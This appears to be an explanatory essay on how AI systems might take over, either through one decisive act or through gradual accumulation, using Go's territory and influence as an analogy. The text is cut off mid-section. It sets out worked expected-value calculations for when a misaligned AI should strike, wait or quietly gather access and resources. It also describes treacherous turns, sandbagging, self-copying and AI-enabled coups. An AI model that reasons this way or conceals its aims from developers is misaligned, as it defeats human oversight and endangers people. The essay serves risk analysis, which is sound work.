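# Gradual AI Power Accumulation and the Analogy with Encirclement in Go

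## Two pictures of takeover and the rules of Go

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether AI systems could come to hold power over people through one decisive act or through many small gains. Most accounts describe a decisive act, such as a coup, a sudden strike, or a breakout from a laboratory followed by a quick victory. Others describe accumulation, in which AI systems take on more and more of the work of companies and governments until people can no longer reverse the change. The board game Go is a natural model for accumulation because a player wins by enclosing more of the board than the opponent, and the winning margin usually builds up over the whole game.

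Each of these accounts is a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where people could stop it. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) compares threat modelling to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers ask which failures are plausible enough to guard against without having to prove that any will happen. A threat model can also be conditional. Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades and that change will stay slow enough for people to follow, then asks what could still go badly wrong. Much of the dispute about takeover is over assumptions like these.

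A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold most of the power over the human future and people cannot take it back. If a group of people used AI to seize a country, that would not count, since people would still hold the power. The definition covers any way the AI systems might gain that power. An earlier paper, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), uses the word more narrowly, for AI systems that actively seize power, and sets aside the case in which AI spreads until the world is too complex for people to steer. It also distinguishes domination (AI systems illegitimately making people do things they otherwise would not do), incapacitation (people losing the means to build good lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity losing its influence over how civilisation develops). Disenfranchisement matters most for takeover, and in principle people could suffer it while living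 in comfort.

Many accounts of sudden takeover also rely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete domination if it chooses to. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the setting. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short EA Forum reference entry, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

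### Speed and intention

Writers in this literature often answer two questions together: whether power changes hands suddenly or gradually, and whether any AI system aims at the result. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one. In the decisive case, a superintelligent AI, one that surpasses human abilities, causes an abrupt catastrophe in pursuit of its goal. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, surveillance and damage to markets, weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse that nobody planned. The contrast is helpful, but it changes speed and intention at the same time. It therefore leaves out an AI system that seeks power and gathers it slowly, which is the case the comparison with Go suggests.

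Other writers treat the questions separately. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers describe loss of control, the umbrella term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It lists speed and intention as separate properties, along with a third, whether the AI actively undermines human control or people passively stop exercising it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, covers only the active kind in its chapter on loss of control, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both. DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) had sorted threat models by path, distinguishing a single AI system with unintended goals that seeks power from complicated interactions between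 systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

Papers on loss of control may refer to the humans' intention or the AI's. The views below differ over the AI's intention. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, study "unintentional" loss of control, meaning that the humans did not intend it, although the AI systems in their scenario do seek power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls much the same scenario "adversarial" because the AI intentionally undermines human control. It calls gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, "accidental".

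Speed also doesn't reliably separate the two pictures. A sudden act may follow years of hidden preparation, and a slow decline may end in a sudden collapse, as it does in Kasirzadeh's accumulative case. The useful test is whether power changes hands in one step that people could later identify as the moment they lost, or across many steps, none of which looks like that moment.

Four views follow from the answers. The decisive-move view holds that an AI takeover would happen through one sudden act, prepared in secret. The positional view holds that AI systems with aims of their own would gain power through many small, secure gains. The no-planner view holds that people could lose control through competition and delegation without any AI seeking power. The sceptical view does not fit the grid because it holds that institutions, conflict and slow adoption will check AI power whether it comes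 suddenly or gradually.

| | An AI system seeks power | No AI system seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| **Power changes hands in one step** | Decisive-move view | A fast accident |
| **Power changes hands over many steps** | Positional view | No-planner view |

The top right cell has scenarios but no school of thought associated with it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* gives an example in which many AI systems compete for energy, or for cash in financial markets, and exhaust the supply before people can intervene. That would be a disaster, but it would not by itself leave AI systems in power.

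### Capture, life and territory

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, which are called points. The standard grid has 19 lines each way and 361 points, and beginners often play on a smaller one with 9 lines each way and 81 points. Black moves first. All stones are alike, and a stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it and takes it off the board.

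Capture depends on liberties. In the rules of the American Go Association, a liberty is an empty point directly above, below, left or right of a stone. Diagonal points do not count. A player captures a stone by occupying its last liberty. A stone in the middle of the board has four neighbouring points, so its capture takes four enemy stones. At the edge there is no point on one side, and three stones are enough. In the corner two sides are missing, and capture takes two. Here Black (X) has just surrounded three white stones (O), one in each kind of place, and is about to remove them:

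```
O X . . X O X . .
X . . . . X . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . X . . . .
. . . X O X . . .
. . . . X . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A straight chain of *n* stones in open space has 2*n* + 2 liberties, so two touching stones have six, and the opponent must fill all six to capture either stone. Encirclement in Go means capturing stones by occupying every empty point next to them. In strategy more broadly, it means removing an opponent's options until resistance fails.

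Enclosing empty space also takes fewer stones near the edge. Surrounding a three-by-three block of points takes twelve stones in the centre, nine at the side and six in the corner. Players therefore tend to start in the corners and work towards the middle.

An eye is an empty point inside a group, and the Irish Go Association's *How To Play Go* gives the rule of thumb that a group with two eyes is impossible to kill. Most rules forbid a player to place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. The opponent can capture a group with only one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing in the eye, which takes the last liberty. If the group has two eyes, a stone in either one leaves the other open, so the move captures nothing and is illegal. Players call such a group alive, and its owner can leave it alone for the rest of the game.

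The game ends when both players pass, normally because neither has anything left to gain. Territory consists of the empty points that one side has enclosed and the other can no longer successfully contest. Under Chinese rules a player's score is this territory plus the player's own stones on the board. Here is a simplified final position on a small board:

```
. . . . X O . . .
. . . . X O . . .
. . X . X O . O .
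. . . . X O . . .
. X . . X O . . .
. . . . X O . O .
. . X X X O . . .
. . . X O O . O .
. . . X O . . . .
```

Black has 13 stones and 30 points of territory, for a total of 43. White has 13 stones and 25 points of territory, for a total of 38. Black wins by five, but White holds 47 per cent of the board and Black cannot capture the white stones. This score leaves out komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second. Komi is usually between 5.5 and 8 points, according to the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Glossary*, so White would have won this game with it.

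A chess player who checkmates the opponent, attacking the king so that it cannot escape, wins no matter how many pieces the opponent has left. Even a player who is well ahead on material can lose by overlooking a single move. In the decisive-move view, takeover works roughly like this. Go has no piece whose loss ends the game, and a player who loses a dozen stones in one corner can make up for them elsewhere.

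But a win at Go is very different from a takeover as defined above. Black's 53 per cent is a win only because the players have agreed to stop and compare totals. Politics has no such stopping point, and a side with 47 per cent of the power in a country would keep using it. Anyone who draws on Go, as Scott Boorman did when he used the game to interpret Mao Zedong's wars, has to explain why a modest lead would last or grow.

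### Influence and forcing moves

For most of a game there is little finished territory to count, so players judge the position by influence, the effect of placed stones on the open points around them. Programmers have had to define influence precisely. The manual of GNU Go, a free Go-playing program, describes every living stone as a source of influence that fades with distance. A lone stone with a strength of 100 contributes 33 to the next point along a line, 11 to the one after, then 3, then 1. Other stones block this influence, and so do connections that the opponent cannot break.

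GNU Go adds up the white influence *w* and the black influence *b* at each empty point and makes a first guess at who will own it:

value = ((*w* − *b*) / (*w* + *b*))³

A value near 1 means the point will probably become White's, and a value near −1 means it will probably become Black's. Cubing keeps the value close to 0 unless one side has much more influence than the other. If White has three times Black's influence at a point, the value is only 0.125, or an eighth of a point of territory. White needs nearly nine times Black's influence for the value to pass 0.5. The program then lowers the estimate for regions open on several sides, and later searches for ways the opponent could break into the larger territories.

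The manual sorts the empty parts of the board into three classes, each generally contained in the next. Territory is what the program predicts will become points at the end of the game. *Moyo*, a Japanese term for potential territory, also includes places where territory can easily form if the opponent doesn't reduce them. Area is wherever one player has more influence than the other.

These distinctions also apply to claims about AI. Suppose an AI system drafts most of a ministry's decisions. If officials read the drafts and often change them, the system has at most the larger share of influence, which corresponds to area. If they have begun to sign without reading and the ministry has stopped training people to do the work, the position resembles moyo, because it will become territory unless somebody acts. It becomes territory only when the ministry can no longer overrule the system or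 do without it. Evidence that AI systems are widely used is evidence of area, and proponents of the positional view need to show how area turns into territory.

Strong players do not always prefer secure points. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, had little secure territory as Black while White held three corners, but its influence reached across the entire board. In another game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge, which Go players traditionally regard as a losing choice. It gained four points of territory while White gained strength and influence. AlphaGo then reduced that influence from the top and the bottom and secured a winning advantage. Baker and Fan conclude that the value of influence depends entirely on context. This is a reason to be careful with any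 threat model that simply adds up AI systems' points of access.

A player can also gain ground with moves that the opponent must answer, which Go players call *sente*. Such a move typically threatens a capture, and after the opponent deals with the threat, the stone stays on the board and the player who placed it keeps the initiative. In the British Go Association's *An Example Game*, Black twice threatens to capture some white stones, and White runs away each time. Black's new stones form a barrier, and one more move strengthens it, trapping three white stones inside Black's sphere of influence. The result of the whole game then depends on whether those three stones live or die, so a single fight can decide even a game of small gains.

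## The view that takeover would turn on one decisive move

Much of the vocabulary of the decisive-move view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage could take control with a single action, without a long war, and nobody would be able to stop it.

Bostrom compares this position with that of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine retelling of the relevant chapter, gives several reasons why the Americans did not use their monopoly to take over the world. Governments rarely risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it. Leaders who plan a conquest have to worry about factions on their own side, and bombing some 20 Soviet cities would have caused incalculable human suffering.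 An AI system might accept the gamble, would have no internal factions to worry about, and might be able to disarm other countries without a war. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, adding that whoever had superintelligence first might bring about a bloodless regime change.

It isn't clear that the American lead was decisive. In the online discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. The discussion also covered how a small project could get so far ahead. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,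 replied that even then the team would produce only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom also has to explain why people would let such a system get so far. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he imagines years in which driverless trucks and military drones cause occasional accidents. Each smarter generation causes fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a much more general system and tests it in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves well, so the researchers release it, and once it is strong enough, it strikes without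 warning.

Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. If a weak system openly pursued aims its developers disliked, they could retrain it or shut it down, so it has a reason to cooperate until they no longer can. He also gives two less obvious versions. In one, the system accepts being shut down because it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that leads them to trust the successor more. In the other, the system's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first it does this by being helpful. It has no plan to betray anyone at this stage, so developers who inspected it would find none. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal better, and it hides the idea until nobody can resist.

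One objection is that the theory is hard to test, since a safe system and a patient, dangerous one would both behave well. But it does have testable consequences, because a system needs skill to hide its intentions, and one that acquires this skill gradually should make some clumsy attempts first. Developers would miss that stage only if they explained the attempts away or if capabilities rose too quickly.

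Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the problem, draws a bleaker conclusion in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Engineers normally learn from failure, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure with a system capable of killing everyone. Developers therefore have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He also expects no visible struggle. In his example, an AI system designs microscopic machines, gets laboratories to make the first components from emailed DNA sequences, and kills everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

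The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the broader case into steps that readers can dispute one at a time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether the following will all be true by 2070, with each premise after the first assuming the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works.
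2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

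Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. In 2021 he gave the fifth premise a 40 per cent chance, assuming the first four. None of the premises requires a single decisive move, so a supporter of the positional view could accept the whole argument. The fifth refers to power-seeking "in aggregate", and Carlsmith says he is less focused than other writers on sudden jumps in capability or on one actor dominating the world.

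A decisive advantage makes it much easier to explain why an AI system would try to take over. In a later essay, Carlsmith lists four things the system would weigh: how good its situation is if it behaves, how much it wants the power on offer, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be. If it could take over easily and in many different ways, failure would hardly matter and it could choose a method it didn't mind, so it would need only a slight preference for having taken over. Without such an advantage, all four considerations count, and Carlsmith thinks the classic literature has neglected them.

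### When to strike

An AI system can have a better chance of taking over if it waits, even if it risks being discovered in the meantime. Suppose it would succeed with probability 0.2 if it struck now and 0.3 if it struck next year, when it would have more access and better tools. Its developers have a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering its aims and retraining it or shutting it down. If victory counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0, striking now has an expected value of 0.2 and waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the system waits.

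With a success probability of *p*₁ now and *p*₂ next year, and a risk *c* of discovery in between, waiting is better whenever

(1 − *c*) × *p*₂ > *p*₁

In this example, that holds as long as the risk of discovery is below one third. Replacement by a newer model with different goals would count as discovery too, since it also ends the system's chances. If the probability of success keeps rising by 0.1 a year, the choice looks like this:

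| Years of waiting | Chance that the strike succeeds | Chance of staying hidden until then | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.256 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.246 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the best time for the AI system to strike is after two or three years, when the attempt still has at most an even chance of success. By then, the developers would have caught the system in 36 to 49 per cent of cases. The example shows that a patient AI system need not wait until success is certain, and that waiting gives defenders time to find it.

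Small grabs for power can also be a mistake. Suppose the system secretly copies itself to an outside server, which raises its chance of success next year, if it stays undetected, from 0.3 to 0.35 but doubles the risk of discovery to 40 per cent. Its overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, less than the 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 it would have had by lying low. The decisive-move view's main argument against gradual power-seeking is that each gain short of victory exposes the system while people can still respond.

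The argument depends on the gain looking suspicious. If a company gives the system the same access because it is useful, the risk stays at 20 per cent and the plan is worth 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. The system is then improving its position while it waits, much as the positional view describes.

The calculation also assumes that the system gets nothing from behaving well. If it valued continued cooperation at 0.3, it would do better not to strike at any point in the table. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by making cooperation more valuable to the system, as well as by making a strike harder or discovery more likely.

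### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, works through the same choice month by month in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research with a series of AI systems. The fourth, Agent-4, develops goals that conflict with the company's. It does not try to escape, because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, as long as it looks loyal. Researchers find signs that it is deceiving them, but an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4.

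By the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still manage to "pull the plug". It instead advises officials, trades favours and lobbies. It later reaches a secret bargain with its Chinese rival, and the two governments, believing they have made peace, replace both systems with a joint successor. The successor waits until it has the support of an enormous robot economy, then in mid-2030 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

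The killing in *AI 2027* is sudden, but the scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Over the next two and a half years, they handed over factories, weapons and political decisions, mostly by choice. Judged by whether power changed hands in one recognisable step, the scenario is closer to the positional view than its ending suggests.

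AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of the assumptions. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. Agent-4 expects that the company may well discover its aims, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies itself with the AI system they already use. Later it leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and offers its help to dozens of governments. A higher risk of discovery also makes waiting less attractive in the calculation above. If the yearly risk rises from 20 to 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.15, and an immediate strike at 0.2 is better. Agent-4 can also escape and look for allies, and its path to power from there is long and political.

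The group has also revised its dates. When it published the original scenario, 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI, but not its median forecast. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for an AI system that can replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

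### How coups work

A coup is the closest thing in politics to checkmate. Edward Luttwak explained the method in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968). The plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. They need a few units near the capital, control of the main communications, and enough time for everyone else to hear that the government has fallen, but they don't have to defeat the army.

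Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) why so little force can be enough. Most officers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so what each one does depends on what he expects the others to do. Plotters seize the broadcasting station to shape those expectations. An officer who would suffer equally for backing the loser on either side joins the coup once he thinks its chance of success is above one half. If a broadcast raises that estimate from 40 to 60 per cent throughout the army, the coup succeeds, even though neither side has gained any weapons.

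An AI system might use the same method, so that it would not have to match the world's armies. But soldiers who side with a general expect to keep living under a human government. They might keep fighting an AI system even if they expected to lose, and coups often fail even when the plotters are human. An AI system would probably have a better chance by backing a human faction that people were willing to join.

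*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how people could seize power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and the three researchers think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Much of the worry comes from a comparison with coups without AI, which Davidson discusses first in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse, but AI systems could do their work.

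The report identifies three risk factors. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret, hard-to-detect loyalty into a system, so that it appears to serve an institution while serving one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires.

A successful coup of this kind could easily lead to an AI takeover, though it would not itself be one. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotters would have removed the main obstacles to an AI takeover.

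### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offers three counterexamples to some critics' claim that an AI system would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled through him, then lost the capital to a revolt. In 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, and won. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from enemies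 with more cannons than he had.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only a modest lead in technology and cunning, even if it knows little about the region and its members fight among themselves. An AI takeover might therefore not need miraculous weapons. It could look like a war between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that turn out to be in charge at the end.

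Critics, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, replied that disease was a major reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and Pizarro exploited the civil war that resulted. In Mexico, smallpox killed many of the people who might have resisted Cortés. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century.

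Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had captured the emperor and found important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He added that even if the epidemics had killed 90 per cent of the population, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. The critics thought this understated the damage, because a state that loses so many people also loses its chain of command. Kokotajlo had included a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories of the period.

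Afonso's case best answers the objection about disease, but it is the weakest precedent for a takeover because he captured ports and left the large empires standing. The technological lead may also have been bigger than Kokotajlo allows. The Aztecs and Incas had no effective defense against cavalry or steel, and Portuguese warships outclassed all others in the Indian Ocean. If so, the cases are weaker evidence about an AI system that is only slightly ahead.

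The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are good evidence that a small force can win, but much weaker evidence that it can win in one decisive move. Cortés and Pizarro each began by seizing the ruler, as a coup plotter would, but that wasn't enough. Cortés had to fight his way out of the capital and come back with an army of allies. Pizarro's hostage helped him survive, but the Spanish did not fully control Peru until 1572.

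### What defenders would watch for

On the decisive-move view, defenders should look for signs of preparation, such as AI systems behaving differently when they think nobody is watching, doing worse on tests than they could, sabotaging safety research or trying to copy themselves elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers stage tempting opportunities for misbehaviour and use probes to read the system's internal activity. They also find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, which suggests that the system has been using its abilities to do those tasks badly. The researchers raise the alarm, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind, so the committee carries on. Defenders would need to agree in advance how much evidence is enough to stop. If Singh is right about coups, they would also need a reliable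 way to tell one another that the AI system has not already won.

AI companies have built much of their safety planning around a similar picture. In a typical safety framework, a company lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closer to Bostrom's worry by setting levels for whether a model had enough stealth and awareness of its own situation to undermine human control.

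Measuring what a model can do is a reasonable response to the treacherous turn, because good behaviour alone proves little. But a model that was hiding its aims might also hide its abilities, so the usefulness of the thresholds depends on how well evaluators can draw those abilities out. The thresholds also apply to a model's capabilities regardless of the work people give it, so a system could stay below all of them while a ministry came to rely on it for most of its decisions.

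## The view that AI systems would gain power position by position

On the positional view, an AI system with its own aims would seek strong positions, such as advising a ministry that depends on it. It might do this because it can't yet take over and expects to be stronger later. Or it might prefer a secure share of power to a gamble on all of it, and never try to take over.

### Influence-seeking systems

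Christiano gave an influential version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks things would probably not go wrong through a sudden takeover by one malicious system. Half of the essay describes a society that drifts towards whatever it can easily measure, a scenario that belongs to the no-planner view. The other half describes systems that seek influence.

Developers train an AI system by searching through an enormous number of possible behaviors and keeping those that score well. If the search finds a system that understands the world and seeks influence, that system will score well too, because doing the job well earns it more responsibility. The developers can't tell it from an honest system by its score.

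Christiano does not know how often this would happen. Many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system little by little, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

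Early on, such systems would be useful and look harmless. They would earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice to get more people to consult them. If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed straightforward, seeming straightforward would become the best way to gain influence. Anyone policing these systems would need to understand more than the systems do. Once people could no longer do that, they would have to automate the policing with systems produced by the same kind of training.

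There would be accidents. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to stop officials from decommissioning it. People would broadly understand the danger but struggle to judge how large it was. If they fixed every small failure promptly, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

Eventually society would reach a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have much less reason to behave as intended. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and to spread from one system to the next. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nothing happens, and that their means of responding don't work either.

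As in *AI 2027*, people would have lost their chance to recover before the violence began, so Christiano's account is positional despite its ending.

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which this might happen. AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. People can't follow most of the decisions, so they train the systems on results and rely on other AI systems to catch bad behaviour. Christiano argues that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He expects AI systems to become this capable even in his optimistic futures, where they don't want to disempower humanity.

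One rebellious system would fail because the others would stop it or alert people. Christiano compares the situation to a human revolt or coup, and it closely resembles Singh's account of army officers who each try to end up on the winning side. Suppose an AI system gains *G* from joining a takeover that succeeds and loses *L* from joining one that fails. It should join only if it thinks the chance of success is above

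*L* / (*L* + *G*)

If failure would be four times as bad as success would be good, the threshold for attempting a takeover is an 80 per cent chance of success, and peace is fairly stable. But every position that AI systems acquire raises the chance that a joint takeover would work, even if no system has yet done anything wrong. A war, or a few early defections, could push the estimated chance over the threshold. Christiano puts the probability of outcomes of this kind at "tens of percent", well short of very likely.

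### Acting without a decisive advantage

An AI system could be dangerous long before it was capable of complete domination. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Kaj Sotala, 2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe, defined as serious global damage with at least ten million deaths. A system might gain this advantage by excelling only at manipulating people, attacking computer networks or making biological weapons.

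Competition could also make an AI system act early. If two systems could each take over with enough preparation, each runs a growing risk that the other will move first, so it may act while its own chances are still slim. Or it might want only more autonomy and enough strength to defeat a more powerful rival, without wanting to take over, much as a Go player sometimes plays to make a group live without trying to capture anything.

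People might also give an AI system its position. Sotala lists reasons for releasing one voluntarily, including commercial pressure, moral conviction and confidence that it is safe. A system could also run an organisation while formally confined. It might only give advice, but if that advice had never been wrong, no employee would want to risk their job by ignoring it. In one of his scenarios, Google follows a strategy system's advice and becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code written by the system secretly sabotages other AI projects. An earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), adds that a system that had gained power gradually might later find a way to leap ahead.

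The essay in which Carlsmith lists the four things an AI system would weigh, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), also helps to explain why a system might start small. It deals mainly with attempts to take over the world, but he says that the same reasoning applies to milder gains, such as resisting shutdown or acquiring more resources. In simplified form, a system should go ahead with a plan if

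*p* × (*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

Here *p* is the plan's chance of success, and the other letters stand for the four considerations: the value of the result (*A*), the dislike of the means (*I*), the value of failing (*F*) and the value of behaving well (*B*). With invented numbers, a system that values good behaviour at 0.30 might face these choices:

| Plan | *p* | *A* | *I* | *F* | Value of the plan |
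|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the world | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.130 |
| Gain control of a company's purchasing | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.343 |

On this view, an AI system seeking power would do better to try to take control of an organization's purchasing than to try to take over the world. It would lose very little if it failed, and it would not have to do anything it dislikes.

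Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of a person who wants to spend the week with family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more secure, but it would mean a month away from home. He notes that a takeover might begin, as much human power-seeking does, with AI systems that want only somewhat more freedom, resources or safety. But he expects them to aim directly at takeover at some point, and he notes that human rebellions tend to be all-or-nothing.

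He also hopes that AI systems too weak to take over easily will help people make their stronger successors safe. One reader who replied to the essay was more pessimistic, and expected that if people tried to make harmless plans the system's best option, it would choose plans that looked harmless but also gave it an advantage.

### A secure share or a gamble on everything

The AI researcher Katja Grace questions whether a system with unusual values would need to hide them and wait for total power. Her example is an AI system that wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag or an emoji with stripes and an X, write essays or make videos. If it talked to billions of people a day, it could casually treat its own preferences as normal. Human tastes change a lot between eras, so a capable and persistent system might have a much better chance of changing them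 a little than of taking over the world. This approach works best for goals that a change in taste would satisfy.

An AI system could also gain power by acquiring wealth. Readers of Grace's argument pointed out that anyone who earns an income and buys property already legally controls a small fraction of the world. An AI system with the goal of acquiring paperclips could sell its labour and buy a huge number of them.

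Suppose an AI system can either take a safe 5 per cent share of the world's resources or gamble, getting everything with probability 0.03 and nothing otherwise. If it values shares in proportion to their size, the safe share is worth 0.05 and the gamble 0.03, so it takes the share. If it has diminishing returns, such that the value of a share is its square root, the gamble is still worth 0.03 but the safe share is worth √0.05, or about 0.224, more than seven times as much.

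But owning a share of the world's resources might also make a later takeover easier. Suppose a 5 per cent share raises the AI system's chance of a successful takeover to 10 per cent, and the system loses everything if it fails.

| How the system values shares | Keep the 5 per cent | Gamble now | Take the 5 per cent, then gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their size | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
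| With diminishing returns | 0.224 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The system that values shares in proportion to their size accumulates first and then strikes. The system that values each additional share less keeps what it has, and would gamble only if its chance of success rose above 22.4 per cent. To outside observers, the two would look the same until the strike.

The comparison also depends on how safe the share is. A system that values shares in proportion to their size should prefer the share to an immediate gamble only if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of keeping it, while the system with diminishing returns needs only a little over a 13 per cent chance. Some goals have increasing returns. A system that wanted to prevent anyone from ever doing a particular thing would gain almost nothing from controlling 5 per cent of the world, because anyone in the other 95 per cent could still do it.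 Grace's argument is therefore strong for some goals and weak for others, and nobody knows which goals a misaligned system would have.

### When developers train open gains away

Some readers objected that developers would retrain or replace an AI system that openly promoted its own values. Systems with unwanted aims would therefore end up with either almost no power or a great deal, because developers would correct any system in between.

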